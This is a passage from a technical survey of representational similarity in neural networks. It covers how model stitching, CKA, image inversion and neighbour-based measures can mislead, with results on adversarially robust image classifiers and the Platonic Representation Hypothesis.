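| Colour | random digit on a colour | colour | colour |
| Colour-Only | plain colour | colour | colour |
| Greyscale | digit without colour | digit | shape |

In their first experiment, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on Digit, and they trained and tested the stitch on Correlated images. This follows Bansal and colleagues' procedure, because both networks can solve the task the stitch has to solve. The intact receiver was 97.8% accurate on these images. With a stitch before the first residual block, accuracy rose to 99.9%, whether the sender was trained on Colour or Colour-Only. Both senders beat the baseline at all five positions tested.

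A network that recognises colours is therefore fully compatible, by the usual standard, with one that recognises shapes. As in the four-image example, this happens because colour and shape always vary together in the comparison inputs.

However, a network trained on Colour may still pass the digit's shape through its early layers, even though it does not need it, so the receiver might be using real information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They stitched Colour-Only senders into receivers trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain colours. The accuracy was 100% at every position, while the receivers' own accuracy on digits was 99.0%.

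The 99.0% is for naming digits, while the 100% is for naming colours, a task the receiver was never trained on. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the original procedure and explain that they had to change the task to exclude leaked information. The colour task is also very easy. An untrained sender reached 100% too, as did the greyscale network acting as its own sender. The result shows that a trained stitch can make a digit network sort colours, but it is not evidence that the colour network had learned anything particularly compatible with digits.

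The Correlated experiment avoids the change of task, but it would fail the control that Bansal and colleagues used, because untrained senders also beat the baseline. A defender of stitching could dismiss the experiment as too easy. Smith and colleagues reply that nobody had made this control a condition for using the method, and that success with untrained senders only strengthens their case. Both arguments have merit, but the control would have exposed the problem here, so anyone who relies on a low penalty should run it at the same layer and on the same data.

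The experiments also cast doubt on using stitching to decide which of two networks has better features. Putting Colour-Only features into the Digit network raised its accuracy on Correlated images from 97.8% to 99.9%, and putting Digit features into the Colour-Only network raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each network's features would count as better than the other's. Even stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitch must be doing more than translating between two sets of features.

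### Photographs, birdsong and noise

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 networks. One receiver was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2019 by altering the pictures so that local texture no longer indicates the class. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture, and training on the Stylized version makes them rely more on shape.

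The table gives accuracies in per cent for stitches at three of the six positions. Each stitch was trained and tested on the sender's kind of data.

| Sender and receiver | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 61.5 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 17.6 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes, into birdsong | 25.0 | 46.2 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
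| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The 60.2% baseline is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures; its accuracy on stylised ones is 56.2%. The other baselines are the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

The senders' own accuracies may explain the top two rows more simply than the idea that a shape network can use texture features but a texture network can't use shape features. The ImageNet network gets 76.1% on ordinary pictures and the Stylized network 56.2% on stylised ones. Networks stitched before the final layer come fairly close, at 74.3% and 49.2%, as one would expect if the stitch is just a linear probe on the sender. Stitching from the Stylized network to the ImageNet network could hardly have succeeded, because the baseline of 76.1% was 20 points above the sender's own accuracy. Smith and colleagues also attribute this failure to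 the Stylized network's weaker performance. If the baseline were instead the ImageNet network's 7.2% accuracy on stylised pictures, every position would count as a success.

The earlier positions are therefore more informative. When texture features entered before block 3, the Stylized network scored 61.5%, slightly more than the baseline, even though the features still had to pass through several of its frozen blocks.

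In the birdsong test, the receiver had learned to recognise ten classes of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The stitch then had to make it classify photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy exceeded the baseline only when the stitch was immediately before the final layer. At that point the receiver does no more than a linear probe would, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.

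The noise test, which uses no sender network or images, is much stronger. Smith and colleagues drew one random vector for each of 1,000 classes, made many slightly different copies of each, and fed these to the stitch as if they were a sender's features. With the stitch before block 3, the joined network assigned 96.6% of the copies to the right class, although their only structure was that copies of the same vector were close together. With the stitch before block 2, it classified only 4.1% correctly.

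### What a trained stitch detects

Smith and colleagues conclude that their stitches worked mainly because the sender's features formed well-separated clusters. A little linear algebra shows why this can be enough. Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ be the centres of the sender's clusters, and let $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_C$ be feature vectors that the receiver assigns to classes 1 to $C$. If no centre is a linear combination of the others, there is always a linear map $M$ with

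$$M\mu_c=\nu_c\quad\text{for every class }c.$$

The map can work regardless of what put an image in its cluster, and it can match the clusters to the classes in any order. Smith and colleagues tested this by stitching a greyscale digit network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. Stitching worked at the later positions but lost some accuracy at the early ones. This suggests that stitching can succeed even when the two halves don't represent an image as the same class.

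As expected, doubling the radius of the noise clusters from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0% when a digit network was the receiver. The intact network's accuracy was 98%, so pure noise can look better or worse than the receiver's own features, depending on the radius.

A 1×1 convolution is more restricted than $M$ because it can only mix channels at the same spatial position. This may be partly why noise did not work at the earliest positions in the ImageNet network. But Smith and colleagues trained each of these stitches for only 20 epochs and did not tune the settings, so longer training might have succeeded. A failed stitch could always mean either that no suitable map exists or that training did not find one.

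RSA can also fail to distinguish between networks that encode different features, as Dujmović and colleagues showed in 2022 using artificial datasets. Suppose all circles are red, all ovals orange and all squares blue. A colour network places red near orange and far from blue, and a shape network places circles near ovals and far from squares. Their tables of distances can then correlate perfectly because colour and shape vary together in the comparison inputs. RSA does not train anything, so the strength of a stitch cannot explain the correlation.

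### Matching the features directly

One possible repair is to stop training the stitch on labels. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare the usual method, which they call task loss matching, with direct matching, where the stitch has to reproduce the features that the receiver would have computed for the same image:

$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl\lVert s(S_{\le\ell}(x))-R_{\le\ell}(x)\bigr\rVert$$

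This needs no labels, and for a linear stitch it is an ordinary least-squares problem. Balogh and Jelasity solved it using 100 images, then measured the joined network's accuracy as before.

They tested both methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of whether a layer's closest match in another network is at the same depth, and checked whether its closest match in its own network is the layer itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

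| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Same depth, ResNet | Same depth, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

With task loss matching, many layers appeared more similar to some other layer than to themselves, even though each stitch started from the direct-matching solution. For a layer joined to itself, that solution leaves the features unchanged, so training on labels must have moved the stitch away from a perfect match.

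Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to recognise features that the receiver would not normally produce. In most cases, the detector could distinguish the task-trained stitch's output from the receiver's own features almost perfectly, even though the joined networks were usually very accurate. This is much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than Hernandez and colleagues had. With direct matching, high accuracy came with features that the detector classed as normal.

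Direct matching also did well on a test like Ding and colleagues', which correlates a similarity measure with differences in probe accuracy. When Balogh and Jelasity deleted directions from a layer, the average rank correlation for direct matching ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across datasets and architectures, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for linear CKA. But these tests cover damaged layers, so they don't show whether direct matching can distinguish a network that relies on colour from one that relies on shape.

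### From CKA to stitching error

Direct matching is closely connected to CKA. Let $X$ be the sender's centred feature map and $Y$ the receiver's. The share of the variance in $Y$ that the best linear stitch fails to reproduce has an upper bound:

$$\min_M\frac{\lVert XM-Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}\;\le\;1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\cdot\frac{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F}{\lambda_{\max}}\cdot\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

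Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$, which is the sum of the squared activations along the sender's strongest direction. To derive the bound, let $\hat Y$ be the part of $Y$ that the best stitch reproduces. Since no eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$ exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, we have $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2\le\lambda_{\max}\lVert\hat Y\rVert_F^2$. Dividing by $\lambda_{\max}\lVert Y\rVert_F^2$ and writing the left-hand side in terms of CKA gives the result.

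The bound is more useful when the variance is spread evenly. If CKA is 0.9 and both maps vary equally along 25 directions, the stitch misses at most 10% of the variance. With the same CKA, if one direction holds half the variance in each map and the other 24 share the rest equally, the bound rises to about 53%. A high CKA therefore does not guarantee a good match when a few strong directions dominate the score.

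A good match at the stitch may be lost in later layers, because the receiving network can amplify a small error. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that in large pretrained vision models, a low matching error at the stitch did not guarantee that the final features would match, particularly when the stitch was in an early layer. Training on the task loss also worked poorly at early layers, sometimes leaving the joined network much worse than either original network.

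The bound doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts either. Suppose that, on Correlated images, a colour layer maps each colour to a single point, a digit layer maps each digit to a single point, and the ten points are equally far apart in both layers. CKA is then exactly 1, and a linear stitch can reproduce the digit features exactly from the colour features. The theory is right about these images, since each colour determines the digit. Colour and shape are also equivalent here under the definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, because a linear predictor can read the label equally well from either. Neither the bound nor this definition covers images where colour and shape disagree.

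### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) start from random noise for each training image $x$ and adjust the pixels to find an input $x'$ that gives the sender nearly the same features at the stitch as $x$ does. They then train the stitch on these new inputs, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

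Suppose the sender recognises colours, the receiver recognises digits, and $x$ shows a 3 on red. The sender has to recognise the new input $x'$ as red, but $x'$ need not contain a 3. The receiver's response to $x'$ may then have nothing to do with 3s, and a stitch that learns to reproduce this response will do badly on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same differences between inputs, each responds similarly to $x$ and $x'$, and the stitch can still work.

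The method has to use the receiver's response as the target. Training on the original labels would change almost nothing, because the sender's features for $x$ and $x'$ are nearly the same, and so are the labels.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also replace accuracy with a stricter score. If the intact receiver gives the class probabilities $p$ and the joined network gives $q$, their agreement on an image is

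$$\frac{p\cdot q}{\max(p\cdot p,\;q\cdot q)},$$

which is 1 only if the probabilities are identical.

The first experiments compared networks trained to rely on different cues. With ordinary stitching on labels or outputs, agreement stayed high throughout. With direct matching, agreement was lower at some layers but high again in the deeper layers of convolutional networks and the last layer of transformers. With the new inputs, agreement dropped more sharply for pairs of networks expected to be dissimilar.

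In another test, Athanasiadis and colleagues took networks that had been trained on different sets of ten classes and had not learned a shortcut. They then added small pixel patterns that revealed the class to the data used to train the stitch. All the ordinary methods, including direct matching, learned to use these patterns, so a stitch can make two networks look similar because of a feature that neither had used. When the researchers trained the stitch on the new inputs, direct matching largely stopped using the patterns. A stitch trained to match the receiver's outputs still used them, though much less than before.

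The repair also has problems. In a large vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the output-matching version failed even when the researchers stitched the network to itself, where the correct stitch leaves the features unchanged. The search for $x'$ is also approximate, and in tests on those 100 classes, the new inputs preserved less information about the class than they did on CIFAR-10.

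A low score can also have more than one cause. Inputs that start as random noise may look nothing like photographs, and two networks could use the same features on photographs but respond differently to these inputs. The score would then reflect a real difference between the networks, but perhaps one that never affects their predictions on the data a user cares about.

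## Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

Athanasiadis and colleagues repaired stitching by searching for inputs that produce the same response in one network. Earlier work with a similar search led to the much bolder claim that networks trained to resist adversarial changes learn nearly the same features, whatever their architecture. An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image, often too faint for people to notice, computed to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

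### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training, the standard defence, keeps the images and labels but changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst small alteration of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

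Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ is the alteration and $\varepsilon$ limits its length. Trying every alteration is impossible, so the training algorithm approximates the inner maximum. It computes which change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, shortens the total change if it exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeats this a few times. It then updates the weights using the altered image and the original label.

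The largest $\varepsilon$ in the main experiments below is 3. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, would alter each value by about 0.008, or two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) reports accuracies for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without this training. An attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 75.8% to 26.0%, but a network trained at that level only fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. Training against larger changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images further, to 62.8% at $\varepsilon=3$.

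### Cat ears and cat tails

The claim about similar features comes from *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022). They started from a problem with similarity scores, which Jones illustrates in the blog post *A better index of similarity*. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to cat ears and a neuron in another responds to cat tails. Most pictures that show one also show the other, so the neurons' activations correlate and linear CKA is high, although the networks use different parts of the image. Colour and shape had the same effect in the four-image example.

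Jones and colleagues' remedy, image inversion, makes new comparison inputs that separate such features:

1. Choose a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Record network A's features for the target in the penultimate layer.
3. Adjust the seed's pixels by gradient descent until A's features for it are close to its features for the target.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of images.
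5. Feed the resulting images to A and B and compute the similarity of their feature maps.

If model A relies on tails, the search should give the toucan a cat's tail. It should not add ears, because they would not bring A's features closer to the cat's. If model B also relies on tails, it will respond to the new image much as it does to a cat. If B relies on ears, it will still respond to the image as a toucan, and the similarity score will fall. The search has to start from another image and change it gradually, because the target cat image would match A's features perfectly but contain both ears and a tail.

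Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average linear CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted ones, because much of the apparent similarity came from features that occur together in photographs. However, more robust networks were more similar to every other architecture, whether or not the other network was robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards "a universal set of representations". If they are right, researchers could learn a great deal about all the others by studying one robust network.

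Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently developed a similar test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). Like Athanasiadis and colleagues, they start from random noise and find inputs that produce nearly the same features in network A as ordinary images do. They then compute the linear CKA between network B's features for the ordinary images and its features for the new inputs. A high score means that B's features for the two sets are also similar. The table shows their results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The last two columns give two values each because either network can serve as A.

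| Pair | Linear CKA, ordinary images | Inversion score | Same prediction on inverted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 52.1, 34.7 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 89.1, 90.1 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405, 0.509 | 14.0, 55.5 |

The two adversarially trained networks are slightly less similar to each other than the two normally trained networks when measured by ordinary CKA, but much more similar when measured by the inversion score. The networks' predictions on inverted images support the inversion score's ordering.

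The last row also shows an asymmetry. The two networks made the same prediction on 55.5% of the new images when the search matched the robust network's features, but on only 14.0% when it matched the ordinary network's features, close to the 10% or so expected from guessing. The ordinary network therefore seems to respond to much of what the robust one uses, as well as to patterns that the robust one ignores. Jones and colleagues also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and ordinary networks.

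The inverted images suggest what those patterns are. In the examples that Klabunde and colleagues show, images inverted through ordinary networks look almost the same as the seed, so a barely visible change was enough to imitate another class. Robust networks are trained to be insensitive to such changes, so they required visible ones. When the target was a fish, the search added its fins and skin texture but not the dark background.

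Part of the rise in similarity on inverted images may therefore follow directly from the training objective. Two robust networks have learned to ignore faint patterns, which is a real similarity, but they may still use different visible features or use the same ones differently.

### More measures and more datasets

Jones and colleagues relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity with ten neighbours, and representation topology divergence, which compares the topology of the two clouds of points. They used convolutional networks trained on the full thousand-class ImageNet (ImageNet-1k), a hundred-class subset (ImageNet-100) or CIFAR-10. The values of $\varepsilon$ were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the largest was 1 because the images are small. They compared only networks trained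 on the same data with the same $\varepsilon$.

| Training data | Architectures | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 7 | rises with robustness | rises with robustness |
| ImageNet-100 | 4 | high, but only Jaccard shows a significant trend | rises with robustness |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | lower, and only Jaccard shows a significant trend | rises with robustness |

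On ImageNet-1k, different similarity measures gave similar results, so the original result was not just an artefact of CKA. Results varied more between datasets, and only the trend on inverted images appeared in all three.

The missing trends may have ordinary explanations. Four architectures give only six pairs at each level of robustness, and the ImageNet-100 networks were already similar without adversarial training, so their similarity had less room to rise. The CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 57.5% to 86.1% at $\varepsilon=1$, and networks that have learned a task to such different degrees might well have different features. Even so, a claim that robust networks converge "regardless of exact training conditions" should hold when the dataset changes.

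### Similar features, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions. On ordinary images, two networks agreed less often on average as robustness rose. Their full class probabilities did not converge either, and the similarity of those probabilities varied more from pair to pair. On ImageNet-1k, the feature-map similarity scores therefore rose while agreement between predictions fell.

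Accuracy complicates this result, because less accurate networks can disagree on more images. If their mistakes were unrelated, two networks with the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy would both be right on 57% of images, but two with the accuracy of the version trained at $\varepsilon=3$ would both be right on only 39%. Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the differences in accuracy forced agreement down, and found that the networks could have agreed much more than they did. Relative to the range that their accuracies allowed, however, agreement rose. The researchers give this little weight because the bottom of the range unrealistically requires the two networks' correct answers to overlap as little as possible. The raw figures still show that robust networks are not interchangeable, but they are weaker evidence that robustness itself makes networks' decisions diverge.

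One possible explanation was that the networks had similar features for images on which they agreed and different features for images on which they disagreed, and that the similarity score averaged over both. Klabunde and colleagues computed the scores separately for these two sets, using the ImageNet-1k networks trained at $\varepsilon=3$. By CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure, the features were *more* similar for the images on which the networks disagreed. By Jaccard similarity they were less similar, but the medians differed by the equivalent of less than one of the ten neighbours.

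They do not explain why the global measures show the reverse of what was expected. The two sets differ in their images and perhaps in size, and either difference can change a score, so the reversal may not mean much. But if different features were causing the disagreements, the scores for the images the models disagree on should have been clearly lower.

### Retraining the readout

That left the final classification layer, which is the whole readout when penultimate layers are compared. Klabunde and colleagues removed this layer from the ImageNet-1k networks trained at $\varepsilon=3$, froze the features and trained a new linear layer on ordinary training images for 30 epochs.

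The new classifiers agreed with each other more than the robust networks' original classifiers did, and even more than those of ordinary networks, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. This rise in agreement is more convincing than the earlier fall because the new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally lower agreement. They were also less robust.

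New readouts trained on two models' fixed features should agree when the features are similar enough. If one feature map is a rotation of the other, a readout's weights can undo the rotation, so the same outputs can be produced from either map. If training finds the best readout for each map, and the best outputs are unique, the two readouts will make identical predictions. This argument does not apply to the original readouts, which were trained while the features were still changing.

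Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the features become similar only late in training, which leaves the classifiers too little time to converge. They did not follow the networks through training to test this. The new classifiers may instead agree because they had a different objective, since they learned from unaltered images while the original networks learned from adversarial ones. The researchers also did not train new classifiers for ordinary networks. Doing so might have raised agreement there too, in which case robustness would explain less of the gain.

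Whatever the cause, the robust networks show the same readout failure as the four-image example, although nobody designed them to. Their feature maps are similar but not identical, as they were in that example, so some of the disagreement could come from small feature differences that the original readouts amplified. But much of the disagreement disappeared when only the readout changed, and no similarity score computed at the penultimate layer could have detected that part.

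A readout can also hide changes in the features, as it did in Davari and colleagues' experiments. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them with one of three kinds of attack at one of five strengths. They measured how far an attack moved each image's features, relative to the typical distance between images. Networks trained on one kind of attack lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack, but across all three attacks their features moved the most at the higher strengths. At the highest strength, only 30% of attacked images had their unaltered version among their ten nearest neighbours.

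This partly reflects an unfair test, in which the networks that looked most robust faced a weaker kind of attack. At the same nominal strength, that kind of attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while another kind reduced it by 23.2. The researchers also measured the distances in a three-dimensional embedding of the features, which may distort those distances.

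### What survives of the claim

Jones and colleagues' claim is about features, so different predictions do not refute it. The best supported part of the claim is about which input features robust networks use. Inverted images on three datasets support it, as does a separate test by Nanda and colleagues. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) also supports it. It used a variant of CKA that detects small-scale properties of a representation, and again found that networks with different architectures became more similar as $\varepsilon$ increased.

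Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) give evidence in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that the shared features matter for decisions. They fitted new linear readouts to the features of each of nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one for every pair of object categories, such as cars and chairs. An image's position along a readout's axis shows how strongly the features favour one category over the other. The researchers correlated these positions between networks separately for the images of each category, so that two networks would not get a high correlation merely because both could tell the categories apart.

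The average correlation between robust networks was 0.69, much higher than between robust and ordinary ones. The same calculation on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys gave 0.57. This experiment, like Klabunde and colleagues', replaced the networks' own readouts, and it also showed that robust features readily support similar decisions.

In their harshest test, Nanda and colleagues searched for inputs that left network A's features almost unchanged but changed network B's as much as possible. The inversion score then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including pairs of adversarially trained networks. Robust networks that respond similarly to most inverted images can still respond very differently to images chosen to separate them, which limits the sense in which their features are "universal".

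## Large pretrained models and the claim that they converge

Jones and colleagues claimed convergence only for image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed much more broadly that networks trained with different objectives and data, even when some learn from images and others from text, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, images and sentences are like those shadows, and better models recover more of the reality behind them. If that is right, similar feature maps would be a sign that both networks model the world accurately, which would be a good reason to expect them to generalise alike.

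### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues list the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in both feature maps and count how many appear in both lists:

$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)\rvert}{k}$$

This measure is close to Jaccard similarity, except that it divides the overlap by $k$ rather than by the size of the union. When a vision model was compared with a language model, the vision model received each picture and the language model received its caption, so row $i$ of both maps belongs to the same pair. With $k=10$ and 1,024 pairs, two unrelated maps would score about 0.01.

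They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also depends on exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they settled on this measure after another had given them little support.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on more of 19 transfer tasks were more likely to place the same images close together, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. However, 56 of the 78 were residual networks trained on various sets of realistic and synthetic images instead of the standard photograph collections. Training on unusual images could make a network both weak and different from the others, so this test can't separate the effects of competence and training data.

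The second test compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours. Those that matched DINOv2, one of the vision models, more closely also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The highest score for matching neighbours was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

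### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also work out an idealised case. Suppose a contrastive network learns to tell whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, its best possible features satisfy

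$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+\text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on how often events occur, separately and together. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, replacing each image with its caption changes none of these probabilities. An image network and a text network that both reach the optimum then have the same dot products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA would be 1.

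Real captions leave things out, and pictures can't show everything a sentence can express. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the information the two inputs share to limit how similar the models can become. They also restrict the hypothesis to models optimised for many tasks, since a specialised system may do best with a shortcut. This restriction matters here because most of the networks in the earlier cases had a single narrow task.

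As in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, good performance alone does not guarantee convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) constructs a deep linear network that can converge perfectly, but shows that most solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property.

### Wide layers and deep networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score as more similar simply because they are larger. Take two layers of $D$ neurons with independent random activations. In each layer's table of dot products between inputs, the diagonal entries are about $D$ and the others are only about $\sqrt D$ in size, with random signs. The diagonals add about $ND^2$ to the numerator of linear CKA, the other entries roughly cancel, and the denominator is about $ND^2+N^2D$. Therefore

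$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{D}{D+N}.$$

For 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, this gives 0.976, the value that *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reported for random features. The effect is smaller for real activations, because they vary mostly along fewer directions, but it still grows with width. Chance agreement between neighbours is $k/(N-1)$ at any width.

Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

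Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. If only 5% of shuffled scores exceed a threshold $\tau$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from Huh and colleagues' experiment. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

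The correction shows whether two feature maps have more in common than chance would produce, but not how detailed the common structure is. Two models that both separate animals from buildings and agree on nothing else would still score above chance.

### More pictures to choose from

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how detailed the agreement is by searching for each model's nearest neighbours in a larger set. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a set of millions, it might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

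With ten neighbours, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but it means the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Better language models also no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when there were a million pairs.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million must lie much closer to the input than ten out of 1,024. This is true, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stays stable if $k$ is kept at 1% of the set's size. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the set grew by the same amount. Models of the same kind therefore agree on close neighbours, but vision models mostly don't agree with language models.

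Their tests on ImageNet pictures with long captions show a less clear difference between coarse and fine structure. Within a class, agreement between vision and language models, measured by RSA, was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure the gap is about as large for coarse structure as for fine structure, so the evidence from neighbours is the stronger part of their case.

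Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, extending the old line predicted the new models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than simply using their average would have. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) traces part of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, it correlates agreement with DINOv3 and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

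| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short machine-written captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Detailed human-written captions (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, summarised to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The trend therefore holds in newer models when captions describe the picture well, even if they are short. But these comparisons use only 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they measure coarse agreement. On the detailed captions, agreement also did not correlate significantly with GSM8K scores, although Huh and colleagues had reported a relationship. The paper suggests that agreement with a vision model is more closely related to knowledge about the world than to mathematical reasoning.

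In another of its results, some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored higher on neighbour agreement than the two halves of CLIP, although CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions. The score therefore does not measure how well two models' features can match a picture to its caption without further training.

### Dogs and cars

Coarse agreement can also dominate comparisons between vision models. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which won both tracks of the ICLR 2026 Re-Align Challenge, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. Agreement about categories dominates when the inputs cover many categories.

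The formula for linear CKA shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two layers place the averages of ten equally large classes in the same arrangement, with every pair of averages equally far apart. In each layer, half the variance lies between classes and half within them, and the variation within classes is spread evenly over 100 directions. The two layers' variation within classes is completely uncorrelated. The variance between classes lies along only nine directions, so each of them is much stronger, and

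$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1/9}{1/9+1/100}=\frac{100}{109}\approx0.92.$$

The layers agree on nothing except the classes. On images from a single class, their CKA would be 0.

In the paper's comparison of vision models, the lowest-capacity models were the most similar by CKA. Huh and colleagues' argument about capacity predicts the opposite. The paper suggests that these models have capacity only for the signal that any competent classifier needs. The width bias probably does not explain the result, since small models tend to have narrower layers, which would lower their scores. When the comparison used only pictures of different dog breeds, the shared categories no longer raised the scores, and differences between architectures appeared.

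To be useful for a new task, frozen features may need to distinguish members of the same category, such as the bird species and car models in the nine-loss study. A high CKA on a varied set of photographs is therefore weak evidence that two models will transfer equally well to such tasks. Koepke and colleagues found strong agreement between vision models even on fine detail, but the pairs they describe include close relatives such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, so the two results need not conflict.

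*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that if two properties always occur together, the correlations between activations can't determine which of them a representation is about. This is a philosophical version of the objection that Smith and colleagues raised with their colour and digit networks.

### Shared data or shared tasks?

Large models may be similar because their developers train them on much of the same internet text, which would not require any deeper convergence. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of shared data and shared tasks in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, an earlier version of *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*.

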